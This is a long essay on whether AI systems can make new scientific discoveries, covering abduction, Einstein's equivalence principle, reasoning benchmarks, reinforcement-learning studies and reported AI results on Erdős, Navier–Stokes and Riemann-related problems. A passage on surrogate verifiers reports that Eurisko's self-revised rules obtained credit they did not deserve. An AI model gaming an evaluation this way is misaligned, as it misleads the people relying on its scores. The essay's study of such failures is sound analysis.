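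Einstein worked from a contradiction between existing theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, influences travel through fields at the speed of light. Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, ruled out a universal "now", so instant action at a distance no longer made sense. Physicists could see this conflict in the published theories without a new measurement.

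Zahavy accepts this. He thinks an AI could find the contradiction in the literature, much as a program finds a bug in code, but that finding an error is different from finding the fix. The fix began with what Einstein called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Einstein also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. When the physicist releases objects, the floor moves up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

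This conclusion also had a basis in published measurements. Newton's theory uses two kinds of mass. Inertial mass, $m_i$, is a body's resistance to being accelerated, and gravitational mass, $m_g$, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Near the ground, where gravity has strength $g$, a falling body obeys

$$m_i\,a = m_g\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g.$$

Newton's theory doesn't explain why gravitational mass $m_g$ and inertial mass $m_i$ should be equal, but his pendulum experiments showed that they are, to one part in a thousand. Loránd Eötvös later improved this to one part in a billion. In the elevator, no force acts on a released object, so its acceleration relative to the floor has the same magnitude as the elevator's acceleration, whatever the object's mass. The two situations look the same for every material only if $m_g/m_i$ is the same for every material.

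In the passage that Zahavy quotes, Einstein himself says that the falling observer gave a "deep physical meaning" to the peculiar experimental law that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. In Peirce's terms, the law was the surprising result, and the equivalence principle explained it. An abductive reasoner working only from texts would have had the same result to explain.

Compression helps only a little here. One part in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits, so a theory that allowed every material its own ratio would need about 30 bits for each material tested. But a physicist could avoid this by adding the short rule $m_i = m_g$ to Newton's theory. General relativity removes the need for only that one rule, and its mathematics is much harder. Zahavy similarly says that a theory's simplicity often becomes visible only afterwards. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann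 came close to the right equations in 1912–13 but mistakenly rejected them, and Einstein took about two more years to return to them.

### Thought experiments without a body

Einstein's elevator argument takes a few lines of algebra, and a short program could run it, so the reasoning itself doesn't depend on a bodily feeling. This doesn't show that a program would have thought of the elevator, because the program would only be repeating a discovery someone had already made.

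Feeling could not have supplied one of the principle's main predictions either. A ray of light crossing an elevator 2 metres wide takes about 7 billionths of a second. If the elevator accelerates at the rate of a falling body on Earth, the floor gains about

$$\tfrac12 g t^2 = \tfrac12 \times 9.8 \times (6.7\times10^{-9})^2 \approx 2\times10^{-16}\ \text{metres}$$

on the light in that time, which is less than the width of a proton. Nobody has ever felt or seen this. Einstein inferred that gravity bends light by assuming that the equivalence held for all of physics, not just for objects a person can drop.

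An earlier thought experiment also relied on equations. Einstein recalled imagining that he was chasing a beam of light. As *Einstein World Models* (2026) recounts, he thought the stationary wave he would see was impossible, both from experience and according to Maxwell's equations. The second reason is easy to check. In empty space, an electric field $E$ obeys

$$\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial x^2} = \frac{1}{c^2}\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial t^2},$$

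where $x$ is position, $t$ is time and $c$ is the speed of light. A frozen wave, $E = E_0\cos(kx)$, makes the left side $-k^2E$ and the right side zero, so it doesn't satisfy the equation. The picture told Einstein what to check, and the equation provided the contradiction.

Zahavy could answer that choosing the picture is the creative part. He also cites Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. The remark is good evidence that Einstein thought in images, but people's memories of how they had an idea are weak evidence that nobody could reach the same idea another way.

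As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a controllable world model, a simulator in which an AI can act. He thinks Google's video generator Veo shows apples falling because they usually do in its training videos. He contrasts it with Genie, a model that learned which actions are possible in the scenes it generates. With a more physically consistent successor to Genie, an AI could cut the elevator's cable and watch what happens. *Einstein World Models* similarly proposes a language model that uses a world simulator at a few points in its reasoning, much as current models use a web search or a calculator.

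A simulator could suggest useful scenes, but its results depend on the laws built into it or learned from its data. In a simulator where gravity pulls on matter but not on light, a ray crosses an elevator at rest on Earth in a straight line, but appears to bend in an elevator accelerating through space. An AI that trusted this simulator would conclude that gravity and acceleration are not equivalent, the opposite of what Einstein concluded. To reach his conclusion, it would still have to propose the equivalence itself, or test the idea by observing real starlight. Zahavy himself says the main bottleneck is turning a simulation into axioms.

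If Zahavy's remedy worked, lack of bodily experience would not be a fundamental barrier for world-connected models. He also limits his argument to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics also needs abductive jumps, but that mathematicians can make them by exploring formal systems instead of the physical world. New proofs by verifier-trained models therefore don't refute his argument. However, the light-beam example suggests that theoretical physicists also find some problems by exploring formal systems.

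### Other routes to a theory

One historical case can show that bodily imagination is enough for a discovery, but not that it is necessary. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a public reply in which Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's field equations by a different route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory and treated gravity as the effect of a particle, the graviton. His derivation shows that the equations don't logically depend on falling observers. It is weaker evidence that someone could have discovered them without bodily imagination, since Feynman knew which equations he was looking for and used theories that did not exist in 1907.

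Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

$$E = h\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency of the radiation and $h$ is a constant. At high frequencies, each unit is so large that a warm body rarely has enough energy to emit one. This prevents the infinite total that classical physics predicts. Planck did not have to imagine being a warm body. He used Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the possible arrangements of a system, and at first regarded the units as a formal device.

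Balani and Panda say that the infinite prediction forced Planck to act, and that he had no data pointing to his law. Historians usually say instead that new measurements had shown that the accepted formula failed at low frequencies, and that Planck found a formula that fitted them before he looked for the reason it worked. On that account he had an error signal, unlike Einstein. The example still counts against the claim that a new physical axiom requires bodily simulation.

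They suggest that machines instead lack a physical mechanism that penalizes errors heavily enough to force a change of rules. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems became harder, while its answers showed almost no increase in uncertainty. This is a weakness in a system meant to make discoveries. But Planck lost time and reputation through his mistakes, and it isn't clear why a machine would need an energy penalty instead. Their argument is also about models with fixed weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights after failures, and a program can keep a record of failed predictions and change its hypothesis without retraining.

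In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) replies to Zahavy with a case involving a machine. Farmer describes *identity abduction*, the inference that two structures from different fields are the same. A good diagram can reveal the shared structure by leaving out everything else. Farmer gave a model that handles text and images a figure from work on gravitational waves. The model proposed that the central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence.

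Farmer counts such a case only if the prompt did not contain the match, the model states exactly which objects correspond, the match has a checkable consequence, and the check comes after the hypothesis. These conditions make the claim testable, and he proposes a blinded benchmark with decoys. He does not treat a single episode as evidence of general ability. People with bodies designed the diagrams, but Farmer argues that using a diagram doesn't require the experience that went into designing it. If the episode meets his conditions, it is a counterexample to the claim that every abductive step needs a body, though it does not show that a model can invent a structure that neither field has.

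### New words and the people who make them

In September 2026, the sociologist of science Harry Collins gave a different reason for doubting that language models can make the greatest discoveries. In his view, intelligence belongs to groups rather than individual brains, and discovery at the frontier depends on a group's shared language. His argument, set out by Collins in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, runs roughly as follows:

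1. At the frontier, scientists have not yet agreed what to look for or what counts as a result.
2. They settle this partly by inventing new language for problems that nobody foresaw.
3. Only people immersed in the work and talk of the group can take part in this.
4. Language models learn from existing language and are not members of the group.
5. Therefore they cannot do frontier science.

Collins illustrates the first step with BACON, a program that people in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in numbers that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and which differences were noise. Collins accepts that computers can make new discoveries in what he calls "hypernormal" science, where the entities and relationships are already settled, as in protein folding.

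Collins says that perfect mimicry of human intelligence would satisfy him, and he does not require a machine to have a body or consciousness. He says that whether anyone can build such a mimic is a scientific question, to which the answer is "not yet". His argument, unlike Masi's, is therefore about what machines can do.

The second step holds more for some discoveries than for others. Einstein stated the equivalence principle in words that physicists already used, and the mathematics of curved space already existed when Grossmann helped him apply it. Einstein had trained as a physicist and was in contact with others, but he was working in a patent office when he had the idea behind the principle, so immersion in a field evidently doesn't require working in a laboratory.

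The fourth step fits a text-only predictor, but a world-connected model could join a research group. It could read the group's messages, see its raw data, propose a term for an unexplained signal, and find out whether colleagues adopt the term and whether it helps them predict anything. If participation is what makes someone a member, such a system could meet Collins's condition. Current models may lack something participation requires, such as a memory that builds up over years of shared work, but that would be a limitation of their design.

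Collins also says that scientists "establish" laws rather than simply discovering them. If a finding becomes a discovery only when a community accepts it, neither a machine nor a person can make one alone. A machine could still have the idea that the community later accepts.

### Measuring abduction

Even if a machine offers a good explanation, it may not have reached it by reasoning. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that text-only models have a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance". By this they mean that the models choose words according to probabilities, and that the answers look like reasoning because the models learned from so many explanations written by people. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that models often do nearly as well as people at choosing the best explanation for events in a short story,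 but say that models only generate candidate explanations and do not check them against reality.

A text-only predictor is limited by its lack of checking, but an experiment or another verifier can supply the checks. The point about probabilities is less convincing. Floridi and colleagues observe that whether a process looks random can depend on the level of description. Someone who puts on a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads seems to dress at random to an observer who doesn't know about the coin. Similarly, a process that picks words by probability at one level could weigh hypotheses at another, and evidence is needed to settle whether it does.

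Researchers can gather evidence by asking models to explain something that no existing text explains. Zahavy says that ARC-AGI tests the logical part of abduction, because a solver must find a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. Leading models now score highly on the first version of this test. Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles, but by Zahavy's description, solving them is still abduction from very little data. He would add that the test leaves out physical simulation.

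*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark, Elenchos, in July. The model receives a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a small set of rules for computing with functions), and a second version whose rules may have changed. It must determine from their behavior whether any rules changed and, if so, which ones. Similarly, suppose a faulty calculator gives 7 + 5 = 2 and 18 + 5 = 13. Anyone can see that it is broken, but explaining the errors requires working out that it never carries the one.

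The models often noticed that a system had changed but had trouble identifying the change. They did much worse when several changes interacted, often finding only some of them. Letting the models reason more seemed to help only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. These results support the view that current models are weak at abduction, but not Zahavy's explanation for it, because the lambda calculus has no physical sensations to simulate, so a body would not obviously help.

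Other tests show the same weakness. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. Balani and Panda describe InAbHyD, a benchmark in which models must find the simplest correct hypothesis about an invented world. Models did reasonably well in simple worlds and much worse in complex ones, even after reinforcement learning. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage".

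Results are better when a model is given the exact conditions its answer must satisfy. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests whether models can abandon the answer they would normally give. In a simple version of the problem, a chain leads from one object through a hidden set to another object. With no further conditions, the natural answer is a hidden set of one object. The added conditions require an operation on the hidden set that moves at least one object, undoes itself when repeated, and does not move the object linked to the start. Such an operation moves objects in pairs, so the set must contain at least two objects besides the one that stays in place. Another condition limits the set to three.

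Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models on 259 problems of this general kind. On one set, three models gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials when they were not given the conditions, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials when they were. So these models can drop a default and construct something that the data did not contain. But the researchers gave them the conditions and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself what conditions a new theory of gravity should satisfy.

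## Whether learning from examples limits what can be created

Some critics accept that a machine could make discoveries but doubt that it could do so by learning only from examples. They blame the training method rather than computation itself, so a different method could in principle remove the limit.

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports on a 2026 talk in which Sutton, who shared the award for his work on reinforcement learning, divided discovery into three parts. Variation produces different candidates, evaluation tests them, and selective retention keeps those that work. He finds the same pattern in evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that a generative model produces plenty of variation, but the credit for its good output usually belongs to the material it learned from. The model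 cannot evaluate what is new in its output, so a valuable new idea "flickers away and is lost".

Sutton does not think this is true of all AI. He considers AlphaGo, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code capable of true discovery. In each case something tests what the system generates, such as the result of a game, a proof checker or a run of the program. A person can also do this, for instance by keeping the best of several generated pictures. So the limit he describes applies to a model that only predicts text and works alone, but not to one trained with a verifier.

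One objection is that this makes the claim nearly true by definition. If discovery includes evaluation, and "pure" generative AI means systems that don't evaluate their output, then pure generative AI cannot discover anything, and any language model that did make a discovery would not count as pure.

The claim is more informative if the class is defined by training, because one can then ask whether a model that learned only from examples can judge its own ideas. Human writing contains many reviews and corrections, so a model trained only to predict text could propose ten ideas and then predict what an expert would write about each. Those predictions may be least reliable for the ideas that matter most here, those unlike any that experts have discussed. But AlphaFold, another of Sutton's examples, learned to predict the shapes of proteins mainly from shapes that laboratories had already determined,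 and it also learned to estimate how reliable each prediction was. Its training examples therefore enabled it to produce useful new results and, to some extent, to evaluate them.

### A pun learned one word at a time

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, identify a more specific weakness in next-token training. They used small artificial tasks because it is hard to tell whether an idea is original when a model has been trained on much of the internet. One task, Sibling Discovery, imitates wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents such a joke needs to have the punchline in mind from the start, even though it comes last.

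The task has a set of "parents", each with its own "children". The model trains on triplets that name two children and then their parent, such as (cave, cricket, bat), where "cave" and "cricket" are children of "bat". It must then produce new triplets. Its score is the number of different triplets that are correct and absent from the training data, divided by the total number it produced.

The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then pick any two of its children. This requires knowing only which children belong to which parent, or 1,000 links for 10 parents with 100 children each.

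Next-token training steers the network away from this method. When the network predicts the third word, it has already read "cave" and "cricket", so it only has to find the word linked to both. It quickly learns this shortcut and no longer has a reason to plan the parent in advance. When it predicts the second word, it has read only "cave", so it has to learn pair by pair which words can follow. There are

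$$10 \times 100 \times 99 = 99{,}000$$

such pairs. In general, with $m$ parents and $n$ children each, the efficient method requires about $mn$ examples and the pairwise method about $mn^2$, which is $n$ times as many.

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a model with two billion weights to predict all three words at once, which removes the shortcut. It scored up to about five times as high on this task and a related one as it did with next-token training alone. Models trained only to predict the next token failed mostly because they repeated triplets from their training data.

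The models also did better when the researchers began every training example with a meaningless random string and supplied a new string for each answer. With these strings, the models gave varied answers even when they always chose the most probable token. Nagarajan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a random string lets a model settle on one idea before it starts writing.

These results show that next-token training can be wasteful, but not that it creates a fundamental barrier. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data. Putting the parent first would also make next-token training much easier in Sibling Discovery, though no word order makes their other three tasks easy. A model that makes notes before answering could choose the punchline in its notes, but they doubt that this would search a large space efficiently, because the model might have to write out candidates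 one by one. They tested only supervised learning, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning can add. Their tasks were also inspired only by Boden's combinational and exploratory creativity.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with a verifier provides the evaluation that Sutton finds missing. But the verifier can only score attempts the model makes, so training might only make the model more likely to give answers it could already give. Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts before and after training.

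They use a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average, pass@1 is 0.1%, and pass@1,000 is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, one original model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

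A made-up case with two problems shows how a model can improve and lose ground at the same time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | About 5% | 45% |
| Average pass@1,000 | About 82% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but it can no longer solve problem B.

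Yue and colleagues checked whether the original models had reached correct answers just by guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school-level problems that one original model seldom solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. An original model also assigned fairly high probability to its trained version's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model", the model before reinforcement learning. They limit this conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration or more interaction with an environment might change it.

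In the same study, learning from examples did expand what a model could solve. A model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its original version, no matter how many attempts both were given. This doesn't explain where the stronger model got its abilities, but it is evidence against the idea that learning from examples can never extend the range of problems a model can solve.

One possible reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. ProRL, a paper that *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can reason through. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large gains for a small model after long training, including 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But gains in average performance do not settle the dispute, because the average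 can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks, as in the table.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the usual comparison hides real gains. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256 further, but it still concentrates the model's probability on a few solutions. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

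They also tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of these solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A verifier can therefore help even when no attempt succeeds, because training can make failed approaches less likely.

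Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. However, a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it may have had a small chance of solving some of the problems they call unsolvable.

Other studies from 2026 found that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The original model's most probable answers were wrong, but it solved all 29 problems when given up to 64 attempts at each. However, continuing training for 2,000 steps after progress had seemed to stop modestly improved reasoning.

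*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which some problems suited forward reasoning and others suited backward reasoning. Models that had seen examples of only one strategy used it on harder problems after reinforcement learning, but then stopped improving. At first, a model that had seen examples of both strategies chose between them at random. It learned to choose well during reinforcement learning, but both strategies had come from the examples.

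Studies that look inside the models also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose association with reasoning rose from about zero during reinforcement learning, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both results could be correct, because the two studies measured different things.

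Adding abilities and making existing ones more likely partly overlap. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of solving a long problem shrinks with every step it requires. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of getting them all right is $0.7^{20}$, or about 1 in 1,250. If practice on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from less than 1% to about 65%, so the verifier is much more likely to have a success to reward.

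The complete solution in this example may be new to everyone, even though no single step is new to the model. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. So the claim that a model could "already" solve a problem is informative only if it includes how many attempts the model needed.

### Concepts that no present test can score

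A proof checker can score a new proof immediately, but a new concept may be much harder to judge. Cao and Yang distinguish two forms of this verifier gap. In one, the standard is clear but the result takes a long time, as when a clinical trial needs years to show whether a drug works. In the other, people may be unable to state the future uses that would justify a concept until they have the concept, so no present test can measure its full worth.

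The ellipse shows how long a new idea can take to prove useful. Greek mathematicians studied it for its geometry about 1,800 years before Kepler used it to describe the orbits of the planets. No one in ancient Greece could have judged the ellipse by how well it explained Kepler's data. It survived because people found it interesting enough to study, teach and copy into new books.

Human science therefore faces the verifier gap too. Cao and Yang say scientists partly cope with it because many of them follow their curiosity in different directions, and the community finds out later which concepts were useful. This requires patience and a reliable way to store ideas, but no one has to foresee how an idea will be used. It is also wasteful, and nobody knows how many useful concepts have been forgotten.

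AI developers could copy this arrangement. Cao and Yang propose populations of exploring systems that keep apparently useless concepts for a long time. They also suggest *surrogate verifiers*, quick estimates of a concept's value based on signs such as how well it predicts new data or how much it shortens existing descriptions. But a system can learn to score well on such an estimate without producing anything valuable. This happened with Eurisko, Lenat's successor to the Automated Mathematician, which could revise its own rules of thumb. Some of the rules obtained credit they didn't deserve. Cao and Yang therefore want developers to correct a surrogate whenever real results become available.

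Cao and Yang think no current general system clearly both invents new concepts and revises the standards for judging them. They mention one partial exception, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its verifier along with its solutions as it searches. But if AGI only has to match human performance, the verifier gap is a barrier only if machines cannot cope with it the way people do, and Cao and Yang don't show that they can't. A machine could even leave part of the job to people, who could adopt its concepts and find out over time which ones help.

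### Human language and human limits

In April 2026, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argued that agents built on language models can already produce results that are new, surprising and valuable, but not transformational ones. (An agent here is a program that runs a language model in a loop, carries out the actions it writes, and feeds the results back to it.) Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

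1. A language model is a probabilistic model of human language.
2. It chooses an action by predicting what is likely to come next, so it follows existing conventions.
3. An agent can write new tools for itself, but the same language model writes them.
4. Agents therefore remain "subject to the same human limits" and cannot transform a conceptual space.

Even if agents have the same limits as people, it doesn't follow that they can't transform conceptual spaces, because people have done so many times. The argument needs the stronger premise that a model is confined to what people have already thought. But a model of human language also assigns probabilities to sentences that nobody has written.

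Cao and Yang cite a related result by Avestimehr and colleagues, who show that a system cannot discover anything outside its initial set of possible outputs if retraining never enlarges that set. But a standard language model can produce almost any text from the start, unless developers make it ignore the least likely tokens, and they can change that setting. The practical limit is again how unlikely the model is to produce a good idea.

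Franceschelli and Musolesi are right that choosing likely words favours convention, but an agent can make many attempts and keep an unlikely one that works. Evolution also relies on copying that mostly reproduces what already exists, yet it has produced new forms of life by accumulating rare, useful copying errors. An agent could accumulate changes similarly by storing successful tools and building on them later.

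Franceschelli and Musolesi also allow an exception for models that further training has moved away from the human pattern. Since developers train most leading models further with reinforcement learning, the exception could cover most of the agents the argument is about. Yue and colleagues' results give the argument some support, because they suggest that such training has often moved models only a short way. But that finding concerns particular training methods, and it doesn't follow from a model having first learned human language.

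Franceschelli and Musolesi call what they think is missing *hyperpolation*. Suppose all the examples someone has seen lie along part of a line. Interpolation finds new points between them, extrapolation finds points further along the line, and hyperpolation finds points off the line. They consider a theoretical physics formula that GPT-5.2 derived to be closer to extrapolation, and give a new non-Euclidean geometry as an example of something that would be transformational.

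The history of that geometry suggests that recognizing the value of a changed rule can be harder than changing it. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that the postulate was false, hoping to derive a contradiction. He proved many theorems of what is now called hyperbolic geometry, but mistakenly rejected them as contrary to the nature of a straight line. A language model can easily write "suppose the parallel postulate is false", and a proof checker can confirm what follows, but neither step shows that the result is worth keeping.

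Franceschelli and Musolesi say that recent advances suggest many present constraints could be overcome in the coming years, and they do not claim a fundamental barrier. They also argue that *being* creative, as opposed to producing creative work, requires intentions, an interest in the task for its own sake and learning that continues through experience. Those requirements matter for AGI as Jaeger defines it, but not for AGI defined by performance.

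## What AI systems have discovered so far

Language models have produced results that nobody had before, most of them in mathematics. How much a result counts against the novelty barrier depends partly on whether people chose the problem, suggested the method or picked one good answer out of many bad ones. It also depends on whether anyone independent has checked the result.

### Problems left by Paul Erdős

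The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than 1,000 problems, many of which are still open. AI companies test their models on them, and some early claims of success were wrong. In late 2025, OpenAI announced that a model in its GPT-5 series had solved ten. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), the model had only searched the web and reproduced existing solutions that had gone unnoticed. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, had to delete his announcement (Exame, 2026). Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it isn't H-creative, because someone else had the idea first.

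Soon afterwards the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which is roughly the question of whether certain powers can add up to every sufficiently large number. Aristotle took six hours, and a proof checker accepted the proof. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, pointed out that there were two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that this version was easy because Erdős had left out a condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and without it the answer follows from a known result, Brown's criterion.

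The criterion concerns an endless list of whole numbers that begins with 1. If each later number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it, every positive whole number is a sum of different entries in the list. The powers of two just meet this condition, since 8, for example, is one more than 1 + 2 + 4. Specialists had overlooked for years that the criterion settled the problem as Erdős had written it. Aristotle's proof was therefore new but exploratory, in Boden's sense. A proof checker could confirm here that the proof established the statement, but not that the statement was the one people meant to ask about.

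In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their system had solved nine open Erdős problems, including two that had gone unsolved for 56 years. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the system combined language models with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People supplied the problems and the checker, and the system found the proofs.

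A model can also solve a problem with a method borrowed from another area. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without his help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* notes that peer review was still pending, but Schmitt linked to the prompts and transcripts, so readers can see who contributed what. If his account is right, the solution is an example of combinational creativity.

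### A fluid that speeds up without limit

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a far more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity $\vec u$ of a fluid such as water changes over time:

$$\frac{\partial \vec u}{\partial t} + (\vec u\cdot\nabla)\vec u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta \vec u, \qquad \nabla\cdot\vec u = 0.$$

Here $p$ is the pressure (for a fluid of density 1) and $\nu$ is the viscosity, or internal friction. The term $(\vec u\cdot\nabla)\vec u$ describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion in a small region, while $\nu\,\Delta\vec u$ describes friction smoothing it out. Nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions could concentrate so quickly that the speed grew without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers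 a million dollars for solving each one.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit while its total energy stays finite. In the proof, a vortex spins ever faster as it tightens. The energy stays finite because it depends on volume as well as speed. A region of radius $r$ moving at speed $v$ has an energy proportional to $v^2r^3$, so if the speed grows like $1/r$ as the region shrinks, its energy falls in proportion to $r$. The hard part is proving that the equations allow such a motion.

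About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and another model translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. People chose the problem and may have contributed more. OpenAI began after hearing rumours about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic (which makes Claude), and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took the same route he and Alpöge had been following with the help of Claude and OpenAI's own Codex, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

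Some critics also say that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations. If the critics are right, the agents completed an approach that others had started. The proof would still be new, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can find an approach on its own.

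The mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field once it is substantially rewritten. Until then, it is hard to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, says everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved, which suggests that existing methods were already close to a solution. By late November, the Clay Institute had not recognised the solution, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger result of their own.

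The difficulty of reading the proof also matters for open-endedness, because Hughes and colleagues require results to be both new and learnable by an observer. A long series of correct proofs would fail that test for human observers if nobody could learn from them, but would pass if mathematicians or other programs managed to explain them.

### From 722 manuscripts to the Riemann hypothesis

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the others could contain errors. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called the collection a "slopocalypse" in his blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*.

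One result in the collection concerns the Riemann zeta function. For numbers $s$ greater than 1, this is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The function's zeros, the values of $s$ at which it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, every zero has real part ½. If so, a standard formula for the number of primes up to $x$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 78,627. The error is 129, and the square root of a million is 1,000.

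OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above some fixed number $\theta$ less than 1, which limits the error in estimates of the number of primes up to $x$ to roughly $x^\theta$. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says that people had toyed with many of these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. He had never expected to see the result proved in his lifetime. On this account, the model recombined known ideas to prove a result that experts had thought far out of reach.

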